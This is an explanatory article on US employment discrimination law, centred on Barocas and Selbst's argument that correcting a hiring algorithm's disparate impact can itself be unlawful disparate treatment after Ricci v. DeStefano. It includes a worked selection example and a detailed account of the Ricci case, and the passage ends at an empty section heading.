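# Barocas and Selbst's argument that correcting an algorithm's disparate impact can itself be unlawful discrimination in the United States

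## Disparate treatment, disparate impact and how a selection algorithm is corrected

US federal employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, also called intentional discrimination, means treating a person less favourably because of race, sex or another trait on which the law restricts decisions (a protected attribute). Under disparate impact, a neutral practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group more than others and the employer cannot justify it. A careful employer can usually avoid both. This becomes harder when an employer tries to reduce a disparity that its own neutral practice produces, because it is then changing people's outcomes because of a disparity by race or sex.

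Solon Barocas, a data-mining researcher, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer and former electrical engineer, based an argument on that difficulty in "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (California Law Review, 2016). Employers were beginning to use algorithms to select workers, and the algorithms could discriminate without anyone intending it. Barocas and Selbst argued that the law prohibiting this discrimination might also prohibit correcting the algorithm to remove it. How much of their argument is right depends on the wording of a statute and on exactly how an engineer corrects the algorithm.

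### Disparate treatment

The statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers private and public employers. Its central provision, section 703, is codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code and bars an employer from refusing to hire, dismissing or otherwise discriminating against any individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Because the provision refers to race in general, a white applicant can sue under the same words as a black applicant. It also protects individuals, so an employer cannot defend against a rejected man's claim by pointing out how many other men it hired.

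The provision does not require hostility, so an employer that sorts applicants by race for a generous reason can still violate it, although courts have allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans. Since 1991 a plaintiff has only had to show that race was "a motivating factor" for the practice, among others, not that it decided the matter.

### Disparate impact

The second theory came from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them black. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company openly kept its black workers in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. When it ended that policy, it required a high-school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. New recruits to the better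 departments needed a diploma and had to pass two aptitude tests, with pass marks that about half of all high-school graduates would have missed.

Black and white workers faced the same requirements, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the requirements affected the two groups differently. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. In a separate case, a battery that included both of Duke Power's tests had passed 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates. The company had not seriously studied whether the requirements were related to the work. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotion.

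In *Griggs*, Chief Justice Burger held for a unanimous Supreme Court that an employer's good intentions do not make a requirement lawful if it excludes black workers and has not been shown to relate to the job. He read Title VII as aimed at the consequences of employment practices, not simply at motives. But opponents of racial correction in the later dispute can also quote the opinion, because Burger wrote that Title VII does not require employers to hire anyone for belonging to a minority and that Congress had outlawed "discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority".

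For two decades, disparate impact law came only from court decisions. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made these cases harder for plaintiffs to win by requiring them to persuade the court that the employer's justification failed. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed that part of the decision and wrote disparate impact into Title VII as section 703(k). A disparate impact case now has three steps.

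The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. An unbalanced workforce is not enough. If the elements of the employer's process are "not capable of separation for analysis", however, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A model that combines several hundred variables into a single score seems a good candidate for that exception.

The statute does not fix how large a disparity must be. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which administers Title VII, and three other federal bodies set out the usual yardstick in their joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). Under the four-fifths guideline, the agencies divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and generally regard a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for enforcement, not a definition of discrimination.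 A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very small numbers.

Once the plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress defined neither phrase. Under the guidelines, the employer is expected to validate the procedure, typically with a study showing that its scores predict important elements of job performance or correlate significantly with them. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that courts were "all over the map" on how strictly to read "necessity". The disagreement has since widened. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department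 office that advises the executive branch on law. Under its standard, selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones would be unlawful. The opinion does not bind courts. Former agency leaders have attacked its standard, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

An employer that proves its justification can still lose at the third step if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative (another practice that serves the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity) and the employer refuses to adopt it. Under the guidelines, an employer should look for alternatives earlier, while validating a procedure, and should use the one with the lesser adverse impact when two are substantially equally valid. This requires the employer to compare the procedures' results by race.

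Congress seems to have foreseen some of the danger. Subsection (j) provides that Title VII does not require preferential treatment of any group because of a numerical imbalance, and subsection (k)(2) bars business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. Neither subsection specifies how far an employer may go voluntarily to reduce a disparity that subsection (k)(1) might make unlawful.

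The EEOC now intends to withdraw the guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency plans to take final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is already at the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove the agency's measure of disparate impact and its validation method. The three steps would remain because they are in the statute, and private plaintiffs could still use them. The National Law Review article notes that it is unclear whether judges would still find the old validation principles persuasive.

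### What the Constitution adds

A public employer, such as a city or a state police force, must comply with the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment as well as Title VII. The Clause forbids any state to deny a person the equal protection of the laws, and the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution imposes a matching duty on the federal government. These duties bind only government, so a private company that rejects an applicant because of race violates Title VII but not the Constitution.

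In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a written test for police recruits, the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the Clause solely because it burdens one race more than another. The challenger must trace the disparity to a discriminatory purpose. A public employer therefore does not violate the Clause through a disparity alone, but a racial classification (a rule that treats individuals differently according to race) must survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law, even if the employer adopted it to correct the disparity.

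### How a model learns, and why deleting race does not help much

Engineers build a modern hiring algorithm from records of past employees instead of writing its rules in advance. They label each employee as good or not good by some measure, then run a procedure that finds which recorded details best separate the two groups. The resulting formula, called the model, scores every new applicant, and the employer interviews or hires those above a cutoff.

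An employer building a selection algorithm must first define a "good" employee by something measurable, such as length of service, sales or a supervisor's rating. Reasonable people will disagree about the choice, and each definition can affect protected groups differently. The training examples may also reflect past prejudice. Barocas and Selbst imagined an employer that had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically black colleges. A model fitted to those decisions will learn to reject them too, because those decisions are the only evidence it was given of what makes a good applicant. Or the examples may include too few people from some groups. If a firm has few older employees, and those who excel have unusual backgrounds, the model will mostly pick up the marks of success among younger employees.

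Deleting race from the records mostly fails as a remedy because other variables carry the same information. American cities are segregated by residence, so a postal code is a fair guide to race, and a model that cannot use race can use the code instead. A permitted variable that stands in for race in this way is called a proxy. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim reports that researchers disagree about what fairness means but agree that blinding a model to race does not prevent biased results. Blinding also removes the information an auditor needs to find those results.

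Deleting the proxies as well is difficult because many of them are legitimately useful predictors, and an employer that removed everything correlated with race might have no working model left. Evolv, a firm that built tools to predict staff turnover, found that distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of who would leave. Evolv dropped the variable because it knew that distance could track race, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely a variable must correlate with race before it becomes worrying, or how relevant to the job it must be to justify keeping it despite the correlation.

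The law copes better with disparate impact from an inaccurate model than from an accurate one. If a model is inaccurate about a group because its training examples were tainted or too few, a plaintiff can attack it as a poor predictor. But an accurate model can reproduce a real difference that earlier discrimination has left in schooling, housing or wages, and it may well pass validation. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, pointed out that asking whether a data-mined model is job-related is close to a tautology if "job-related" means only statistically correlated with the job, since engineers build such models by finding correlations. Against an accurate model, a plaintiff probably has a better chance at the third step, by showing that there is a less discriminatory alternative, which will often be a corrected version of the same model.

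### Three places to intervene

Remediation is any step that reduces a disparity between groups in an algorithm's outcomes. It can involve changing the data, the training process or the outputs.

An engineer can correct the data before building the model by collecting more examples from a group underrepresented in the records, giving that group's existing examples more weight, discarding ratings from a supervisor with a known bias, dropping a variable such as commuting distance, or choosing another measure of a good employee. Someone has to know the race or sex of the people in the records to identify which corrections are needed, but the model does not use an applicant's race when it later scores them.

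Work in training changes what the procedure looks for. Ordinary training picks the model's parameters, written θ, to make the prediction error L(θ) as small as possible. A common correction adds a penalty:

minimise L(θ) + λ · D(θ)

Here D(θ) measures the disparity, for example the difference between the groups' average scores, and λ is a number the engineer chooses. At λ = 0 the result is the ordinary model. As λ rises, the resulting model has a smaller disparity but slightly more error. Training requires each past employee's group to compute D, but the finished model can score applicants without knowing their group, so that any two applicants with the same recorded details get the same score.

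Correcting the outputs leaves the model unchanged but changes how the employer uses its scores. The simplest method is to set a different cutoff for each group, known as a group-specific threshold. This requires no retraining and lets the employer reach almost any selection rate it likes. It also requires the employer to know each applicant's group when making the decision and to act on that information. Section 703(l) forbids different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests, so this technique carries the greatest legal risk.

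### A thousand applicants

Suppose an employer has 240 places and 1,000 applicants, 600 of one race (group A) and 400 of another (group B). A model scores every applicant without using race as an input, and the employer applies a single cutoff.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of rates, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Selected, single cutoff | 180 (30%) | 60 (15%) | 0.50 |
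| Selected, after correction | 156 (26%) | 84 (21%) | 0.81 |
| Change | −24 | +24 | |

A ratio of 0.5 is far below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8, and chance is an implausible explanation because the gap of 15 percentage points is more than five standard errors wide. The employer corrects the disparity while keeping its total hires at 240. Hiring 156 people from A and 84 from B raises the ratio to about 0.81. This is the smallest change that meets the guideline, since 157 and 83 would give 0.79. Equal rates would require 144 and 96, so a gap of five percentage points remains. That gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just small enough that statisticians would customarily attribute it to chance.

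Because the number of places is fixed, 24 people in A lose places that 24 people in B gain. An employer able to hire 276 could have kept all 180 from A and taken 96 from B, for a ratio of exactly 0.8. Which people lose places depends on the technique. With group-specific thresholds, they are the lowest scorers among the original 180, and anyone with the list can identify them. A retrained model ranks everybody afresh, so more than 24 people may move in each direction, for a net change of 24.

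If the employer used separate cutoffs, each of the 24 rejected applicants can say that an applicant from B with the same score got the job. That looks like disparate treatment in its plainest form, and the employer cannot plead business necessity. If it retrained the model and then applied one cutoff to everyone, they would have to challenge its reason for preferring the second model, which was the racial pattern in the first model's results. The employer will answer that the first model may itself have been unlawful, and that rejected applicants from B could have sued over it. Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer that takes race-based action on that ground needs a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit. The employer might add that nobody acquires a right to a job by ranking higher under one model when another, just as good at predicting performance, would have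 ranked the applicants differently. The dispute is then whether the employer refused 24 people a job because of their race or only stopped using a bad cutoff.

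## The argument as Barocas and Selbst made it

The argument that covers these 24 people takes up six pages, 723 to 728, near the end of Barocas and Selbst's long essay *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (first draft 2014; final version in the *California Law Review*, 2016). In Part I they describe how a model comes to discriminate without anyone intending it. In Part II they conclude that Title VII would not reach much of that discrimination. In Part III they divide the obstacles to reform into internal and external ones. The internal obstacles are the technical difficulties of working out what is wrong with a model and what a better one would look like. The external obstacles are the political and legal constraints that would remain even if engineers solved the technical problems. The main one is that the correction may itself be discrimination.

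Barocas and Selbst wrote more for people who might change the law than for an employer with a model to fix. They discuss what Congress could require and what an employer could do voluntarily close together, so readers have to distinguish the two.

### Four premises

Barocas and Selbst did not number their premises, but the argument needs four:

1. An employer cannot find and correct a disparity without considering who belongs to which protected group.
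2. Changing outcomes on that ground is disparate treatment.
3. Under *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employer may do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence for expecting disparate-impact liability otherwise.
4. Employers will seldom have one.

If all four are true, an employer that discovers a disparity in a model it already uses can rarely correct the disparity lawfully.

Considering group membership is necessary almost by definition, because a disparity is a difference between groups and nobody can measure one without sorting the records by group. The employer with a thousand applicants had to count 180 out of 600 in one group and 60 out of 400 in the other before it knew of a problem. Barocas and Selbst made the same point about the repair. To correct biased training data that give a model a disparate impact, an employer must first consider who is in the protected class, which makes the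 remedy race-conscious whatever technical form it takes. This is hard to dispute only because "consider" is so broad. It covers both an auditor who tabulates selection rates by race and a manager who then lowers the cutoff for one race, and most people would want to judge those two acts differently.

The second premise explains why the correction would be illegal. Barocas and Selbst took it from *Ricci*, in which New Haven refused to certify the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. In one sense the city treated all the candidates alike, since it discarded everybody's results. As Barocas and Selbst read the decision, the Supreme Court held that this outwardly neutral act was a race-conscious remedy, and therefore disparate treatment of the mostly white firefighters who stood to gain promotion. On that reading, an employer can commit disparate treatment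 without sorting individuals by race, if it changes the results because of race. A retrained model with one cutoff for everybody could then be challenged on the same ground as a separate cutoff for each group. Much of the later criticism targets this step. Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, asks first whether taking account of race is discrimination at all.

In Part II, Barocas and Selbst had already taken a strict view of disparate treatment. They argued that an employer who feeds a protected attribute into a model is making a classification, which is a legal harm in itself even if it changes no one's score. They saw irony in this, because a model with enough other variables can usually reconstruct the attribute, so the forbidden input hardly affects who gets the job.

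On page 725 of the printed essay, Barocas and Selbst misstated the exception in *Ricci*. They wrote that the employer needs a strong basis in evidence that the results would lead to actual "disparate treatment liability", but the Court's standard concerns disparate-*impact* liability. Taken literally, their sentence would let an employer treat people differently by race only when it expected to lose a suit for intentional discrimination, which makes little sense. They plainly meant disparate impact, because they later described the standard as evidence that someone would successfully sue the employer for disparate impact. The passage needs correcting when quoted, but the argument does not depend on the error.

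They also did not think the exception was especially secure. They observed that *Ricci* was a narrow holding, but that the Court's reasoning did not seem to require the strong-basis standard and the opinion exposed a more general conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact. If they were right, a later Court could follow the same reasoning and give employers less room to correct a disparate impact.

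### Why an employer would seldom have the evidence

Barocas and Selbst gave the fourth premise the least explicit support. Most of the case for it is in Part II, where they were addressing a different question, whether people whom a model disadvantages could win a disparate impact suit.

Such a plaintiff needs more than a disparity to win. In the example, a ratio of 0.5 would get the rejected applicants from group B past the first step, but the employer could then try to prove that its model was job-related. In Part II of the essay, Barocas and Selbst conclude that models built to predict legitimately job-related traits have a good chance of passing. They explained why in their 2015 testimony to the EEOC. An employer can validate a data-mined model either as a predictor of job performance or as a measure of a human trait that matters to performance, such as honesty, and both methods depend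 on showing a statistically significant correlation. An employer presumably uses a model because it predicts something, so the remaining question is whether what it predicts matters enough to the job. They told the commissioners that, on the more lenient reading of "necessity", "if a test is predictive, it need not be perfect."

If the employer's model predicts performance well, the applicants from B would probably lose their suit. The employer then has no strong basis for expecting to lose, and under *Ricci* it cannot lawfully move 24 places from A to B without one. The better a model predicts, the weaker the employer's legal ground for correcting it. This is an inference from two parts of the essay. Barocas and Selbst made both points but did not connect them in Part III, where their argument depends on the premise.

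The inference is less secure for a model that predicts badly, because the employer has more to fear from a lawsuit and therefore some basis for acting. But Barocas and Selbst thought that even plaintiffs challenging such a model would have trouble. Suppose supervisors have underrated women for years, and the employer trains a model on their ratings. There are no unbiased ratings to compare it with, so the model will do well on the standard tests. If the plaintiff can show a skewed result but cannot identify what caused it, a court is unlikely to find that the employer "refused" an alternative nobody can describe. Many employers also buy their software from someone else and could not repair it. Only a stricter rule of business necessity, under which a test must measure a true minimum requirement for the job, would ensure that courts rejected faulty models. Barocas and Selbst expected such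 a rule to all but halt data mining.

"Seldom" is thus a forecast about litigation that depends on plaintiffs being unable to produce a better model. If someone produces a model that predicts as well as the original with a smaller disparity, an employer that rejected it could be liable at the third step. The argument is strongest when reducing the disparity makes the model less accurate.

### Correction before the model is used

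Barocas and Selbst did not claim that all remediation is illegal. Besides the strong-basis exception, they noted that the Court in *Ricci* had left employers free to adjust a test while designing it. A correction might therefore not formally conflict with *Ricci* if the employer makes it before applying the model to any candidate. The employer needs the strong basis in evidence only once it has begun to make decisions with the model.

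This is a large concession, because much of what engineers do to reduce disparities, such as collecting more examples or choosing another measure of a good employee, happens before a model scores its first applicant. But Barocas and Selbst gave it little weight because they expected that, unless employers audited every model before using it, disparities would come to light only when people complained, after the design stage was over. They thought a general duty to audit in advance would disrupt industry so much that it was effectively impossible. That is a judgment about what industry would tolerate in 2016. A reader who disagrees with it can accept everything they said about *Ricci* and still conclude that employers can lawfully correct their models if they check for disparities early enough.

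Barocas and Selbst were more optimistic about correction in their July 2015 testimony to the EEOC. They said that because any definition of a good employee is partly subjective, designers must take a predicted disparate impact into account "from the very outset" to avoid it. They suggested that data miners try several definitions that serve the same goal, including some they consider less than ideal. Many employers adopt data-driven hiring to get rid of bias, they said, and those that find their models adding new kinds of bias can "correct course". These employers might even advertise that they had done so to distinguish themselves from competitors.

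The testimony never mentions *Ricci*, but the omission probably means little. Barocas and Selbst had expressly limited their discussion of Title VII to disparate impact, and the essay with the *Ricci* argument was already on its way to publication. The testimony does not distinguish between two meanings of "correct course": building a better model for the next round of applicants, which is consistent with the essay, and changing the results of a round the employer has already run, which is harder to reconcile with it.

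They also recommended steps that leave the selection procedure alone. Data mining sorts people by how well they are likely to do in the existing workplace, but an employer can change that workplace. More on-the-job training, hours that suit parents, or a culture more welcoming to underrepresented groups could change who succeeds and, in time, make the model's predictions wrong. These changes don't reject any particular applicant, so the argument from *Ricci* has little force against them.

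### Two consequences for a legislature

Barocas and Selbst drew two consequences from *Ricci*, depending on whether engineers can overcome the internal difficulties.

Where an algorithm's disparate impact can be corrected, a law that requires or enables the correction may conflict with *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an amendment to Title VII that would require employers to make their training data and models auditable. Auditability alone may not seem to affect anyone's prospects, but the purpose of an audit is to find biases so that someone can correct them. An employer would have to consider protected class to make the correction, so the amendment would lead it to do what *Ricci* restricts.

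The example shows less than it may appear to, because an employer can comply with a duty to make records auditable without altering a single decision. The conflict arises only if the employer then alters decisions to correct a disparity, having missed the chance to correct it at the design stage. The word "afoul" is also questionable, because *Ricci* interpreted Title VII, which Congress can amend. If an amendment expressly authorised the correction, an objector would have to rely on the Constitution, and the Court in *Ricci* declined to rule on the constitutional question.

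Where engineers cannot overcome the internal difficulties, Barocas and Selbst saw no remedy except to change who is selected until the proportions are acceptable. They thought that a law requiring this would face constitutional problems. One such difficulty arises when an employer's whole record of who performed well comes from biased supervisors. There is often "no obvious method to adjust historical data to rid it of this taint," they write in the abstract. The engineer knows that the ratings for women are too low but cannot find out by how much, or for which women. The employer can still see that it is hiring too few women and hire more of them, but this changes the outcome without correcting the ratings. In the abstract, Barocas and Selbst describe such measures as treading on "legally and politically disputed terrain", which stops short of calling them unlawful.

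### When data mining goes right

The other source of such cases is a model with no error in it. In the essay's conclusion, Barocas and Selbst separated the outcomes in which data mining goes "wrong" from those in which it goes too "right". It goes wrong when someone makes an innocent mistake in building the model, such as training it on a sample that leaves some people out or describing people too coarsely. It goes too right when the model is as accurate as anybody could have made it and the disparity remains because the qualities the employer wants are unevenly distributed. In the testimony, the two groups are models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good".

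The distinction matters to the argument because it affects what an employer gives up by correcting a disparity. An employer might give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university. Barocas and Selbst noted that members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious institutions at lower rates, so a model with little other information will systematically misjudge capable applicants from those groups. The employer can reduce the disparity by gathering finer detail about all applicants. That costs money, but it also finds good workers the firm was missing, and Barocas and Selbst expected that employers would sometimes do it for profit alone. When the model is already accurate, any change that narrows the gap will make its predictions worse. The employer then has no commercial reason to make the change and, on the inference from Part II, no legal excuse for making it.

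*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply published online by the *California Law Review*, addresses this case. It is written as an opinion of the supreme court of the fictional State of Zootopia on an algorithm that predicts a legitimate goal but also has a disparate impact. It agrees with the essay that such models raise fundamental questions about the purpose of discrimination law, but describes itself as slightly more optimistic.

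In practice, an employer may not know which kind of model it has. The model trained on biased supervisors' ratings is flawed, but it predicts those ratings very well and passes every test the employer can run. It will probably count as accurate for legal purposes, although nobody who knew about the bias in the ratings would call its results fair.

### Anticlassification and antisubordination

Lawyers who disagree about whether to correct an accurate model usually disagree about the purpose of discrimination law. On the anticlassification view, the law forbids decision-makers to sort people by protected traits, whoever benefits. On the antisubordination view, the law aims to end the lower standing of disadvantaged groups, so a practice that keeps a group down is suspect even if the procedure was faultless. People who hold the first view tend to defend disparate treatment doctrine, and people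 who hold the second tend to defend disparate impact doctrine, though Barocas and Selbst warned that the two doctrines have never corresponded exactly to the two views.

For much of the law's history, judges could leave the disagreement unsettled. An employer that refuses to hire black workers violates both principles. A model that misjudges black workers usually does too, because it is unfair to the individuals and also holds the group back. But the principles lead to different conclusions when an accurate model has a disparate impact. Someone committed only to anticlassification may be content with the result because the employer did not consider race, while someone who wants a measure of substantive equality will find it deeply unsatisfying. Grimmelmann (2014), reviewing the draft in *Discrimination by Database*, wrote that the limits of strictly race-neutral analysis were already familiar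 in a world where exclusion perpetuates itself, but that the algorithmic angle made the point "new and urgent".

Barocas and Selbst therefore described a dilemma. To correct the disparities that remain when data mining is done properly, the law would need remedies aimed at results, and those require a commitment to antisubordination. Legislatures had not shown that commitment, and the Supreme Court had been moving away from it since *Washington v. Davis*, decided only five years after *Griggs*. A law limited to anticlassification, however, would leave the disparities in place. Earlier decisions had refused to read antisubordination into the Constitution, but they read *Ricci* as going further, with the Court suggesting for the first time that a law serving that principle could itself discriminate against the dominant group. Barocas and Selbst offered no solution and ended by calling for "a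 wholesale reexamination" of what discrimination and fairness mean.

Barocas and Selbst also remarked that even a bare ban on considering race reallocates places, which complicates the anticlassification side. Early critics of the civil rights laws had complained of this, calling the ban a subsidy to black people. In a labour market shaped by discrimination, race may carry some statistical information about schooling or experience that the employer cannot otherwise see. An employer barred from using that information will hire some black applicants whom it would have passed over, and turn away some white applicants whom it would have hired. Few people now think that those white applicants have been wronged. So it is not a sufficient objection to a corrected model that it moves 24 places from one group to the other, because the ban on considering race may do the same. The objector has to show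 that something else is wrong with the correction, most likely the employer's reason for making it.

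## Ricci v. DeStefano and the strong-basis-in-evidence test

Barocas and Selbst built their argument on the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In late 2003, 118 firefighters employed by the city of New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. City officials looked at the results by race, and the city then threw out the results and promoted nobody. The central issue in the case was the city's reason for doing so.

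### The exams and the results

New Haven's charter required the city to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers on a job-related exam. Its contract with the firefighters' union made a written exam count for 60% of the score and an oral exam for 40%. The city paid a testing company, Industrial/Organizational Solutions (IOS), $100,000 to produce both. IOS staff interviewed serving officers, rode with them on duty and sent most of them a questionnaire about the work. They oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. They drew the written questions from manuals and procedures that the fire chief had approved, and candidates had three months to study these. Panels of three senior officers from outside Connecticut marked the oral exam, and two of the three on each panel were minority officers.

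| Exam and group | Sat | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate | In line for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 | 10 |
| Lieutenant, black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 | 0 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 | 0 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1.00 | 7 |
| Captain, black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 0 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 2 |

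All four minority ratios are far below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8. But the groups were so small that if one more black candidate had passed the captain exam, that ratio would have risen from 0.59 to 0.78. For black and Hispanic candidates combined, the gap in pass rates was about 2.8 standard errors on the lieutenant exam but only 1.7 on the captain exam, a gap that chance could explain. The white firefighters still accepted that the city faced a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to get a disparate impact claim past its first step.

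A candidate's rank on the exam mattered more than passing it, because the city filled vacancies one at a time, each from the top three names left on the list. With eight lieutenant vacancies, it could consider only the top ten candidates, all of whom were white. The highest-ranked black candidate was 13th and the highest-ranked Hispanic candidate was 26th. With seven captain vacancies, the city could consider the top nine candidates, of whom seven were white and two were Hispanic. The highest-ranked black candidate was 15th. The lists would have stayed valid for two years, and later vacancies would have brought at least three black candidates for lieutenant into consideration.

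The city's Civil Service Board had to certify the results before anyone could use them. It held five public meetings between January and March 2004, working from lists that showed the candidates' race and scores but not their names. Firefighters on each side threatened to sue if the other side won. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spoke to the board before he knew whether he had passed. He said he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and had spent more than $1,000 buying books and paying a neighbour to read them onto tape.

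Christopher Hornick, a consultant who competed with IOS, testified by telephone. He had not studied the exams in detail and thought them "reasonably good", but said that an assessment center, where candidates act out real tasks, would find better officers with less adverse impact. He also suggested that the board might certify the list and change the process for next time. Vincent Lewis, a black retired fire captain from Michigan, was the only outside witness who had looked closely at the exams, and he found the questions relevant. The city's lawyer, Thomas Ude, urged the board to reject the results because they would expose the city to a disparate impact suit. The board split two to two with one member recused, so the results were not certified. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the exams then sued.

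The district judge ruled for the city, reasoning that wanting to avoid a disparate impact was not an intent to discriminate and that the city had treated all candidates alike because it discarded everyone's results. The court of appeals affirmed in a single paragraph.

### Why the city lost

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, began from the premise that the city had committed disparate treatment unless it had a valid defence. He found that all the evidence showed the city had refused to certify the results because of how minority candidates had done compared with white ones. The federal government, like the district judge, had argued that an employer trying to comply with disparate impact law does not intend to discriminate. Kennedy replied that they had considered the city's objective but ignored its conduct. He wrote that, however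 benevolent its aim, the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white".

Kennedy did not directly answer the district judge's other point, that the city had treated everyone the same. He evidently thought it enough that candidates who had qualified lost their chance of promotion for a racial reason. This reasoning is the best support in *Ricci* for Barocas and Selbst's claim that changing outcomes because of a disparity is disparate treatment.

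Kennedy then had to decide what would excuse such conduct. The firefighters argued that nothing could, even if the employer knew that its test violated the disparate impact provision. He rejected this because Congress had prohibited both kinds of discrimination, and a court should give effect to both prohibitions. The firefighters also argued that, if anything could excuse it, the employer must actually be in violation. Kennedy thought this would nearly end voluntary compliance, since an employer could seldom be certain of that. The city and the federal government proposed that a good-faith belief that the action was necessary should be enough. Kennedy considered this too weak because employers would drop lawful tests at the first sign of a disparity, producing a quota system in practice, and some would use the defense to pursue whatever racial balance they preferred.

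Kennedy took the standard from two constitutional cases. In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986), a school district had laid off white teachers while keeping minority teachers with less seniority. In *Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), a city had reserved a share of its contracting work for minority-owned firms. In both cases, the justices required the government to show a strong basis in evidence that its remedial action was necessary. Kennedy extended this standard to Title VII, so an employer that takes race-based action to avoid a disparate impact must have a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable.

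New Haven's disparity did not meet this standard because a disparity proves only the first step of a disparate impact claim. The city could have lost such a suit only if the exams were not job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. It therefore needed evidence of one or the other, which the disparity did not provide. To show that the exams were job-related, Kennedy cited IOS's careful study of the work and Lewis's testimony. The city had also never requested the technical report on the exams that its contract provided for.

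The city offered three alternatives:

- **A different weighting.** Counting the written paper for 30% and the oral exam for 70% would have let the city consider two black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. Kennedy found no evidence that this was an equally valid way to choose officers.
- **Banding.** The city had previously rounded scores to whole numbers and treated everyone with the same number as one rank. Doing so again would have made four black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. Kennedy held that adopting it after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would violate Title VII's separate ban on adjusting scores by race.
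- **An assessment center.** The only support was Hornick's brief remarks, and nothing showed that the city could have used one in 2003.

Fear of a lawsuit alone did not justify the city's decision to discard the test results. The Court entered judgment for the firefighters without giving the city a chance to gather evidence under the new standard. But Kennedy's opinion left employers free to consider racial effects while designing a test.

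### The dissent and the concurrences

Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, denied that Title VII's disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions conflicted. In her view, an employer that drops a test because it reasonably doubts the test's reliability is not acting "because of" race. She would have required the employer to have good cause to believe that the test could not be justified as a business necessity, so a disparity alone would not have been enough under her standard either.

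Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought New Haven had good cause to doubt the exams. The 60/40 weighting of the written and oral parts came from a union contract two decades old, and the city had never asked IOS, the company that designed the exams, whether another method would work better. IOS's own representative admitted that the exams were not designed to measure command presence, the ability to take charge at a fire. In a 1996 survey, nearly two-thirds of municipalities used assessment centers for promotions, and those that still used written exams typically gave them half the weight that New Haven did. Ginsburg also cited the department's history. One of its 107 officers was black in the early 1970s, and one of its 21 fire captains was black in 2003, when nearly 40% of the city's residents were.

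Ginsburg had two main objections to the new standard. First, the standard came from cases about outright racial preferences, in which race alone decided who lost, and even *Croson* had not suggested that a government needed more than a prima facie case. Second, requiring an employer to show strong evidence that its own test was unlawful comes close to making it prove a violation against itself. Kennedy said that his standard did not require a "provable, actual violation", but he gave no example of evidence that would satisfy it.

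Her complaint about the refusal to send the case back seems fair, because the justices judged New Haven on evidence it had gathered under a more lenient rule. Ude had advised the board in 2004 that a statistical disparity alone could justify a race-conscious remedy. That was then the law in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut and New York. In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), the court quoted its 1984 rule, which closely matched Ude's wording, and acknowledged that *Ricci* had made it untenable.

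Justice Alito, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, cited emails and testimony suggesting that the mayor's staff had decided against the exams early, under pressure from a politically important pastor, and had then worked to make the board's hearings look deliberative. Under Alito's approach, an employer with good evidence against its test could still lose if a jury found that its stated fear of liability was a pretext. Justice Ginsburg replied that the board was independent of the mayor, and that its two members who voted against certification had sworn they did so to comply with federal law.

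Scalia wrote separately, mainly to say that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional. He also wrote that an employer that avoids a quota but designs its hiring practices to reach the same numbers still discriminates intentionally, "just one step up the chain". On that view, a retrained model with a single cutoff would be no safer legally than separate cutoffs for each race. No other justice joined him, and Kennedy's allowance for test design is hard to reconcile with such a broad rule.

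### Three ways to read the decision

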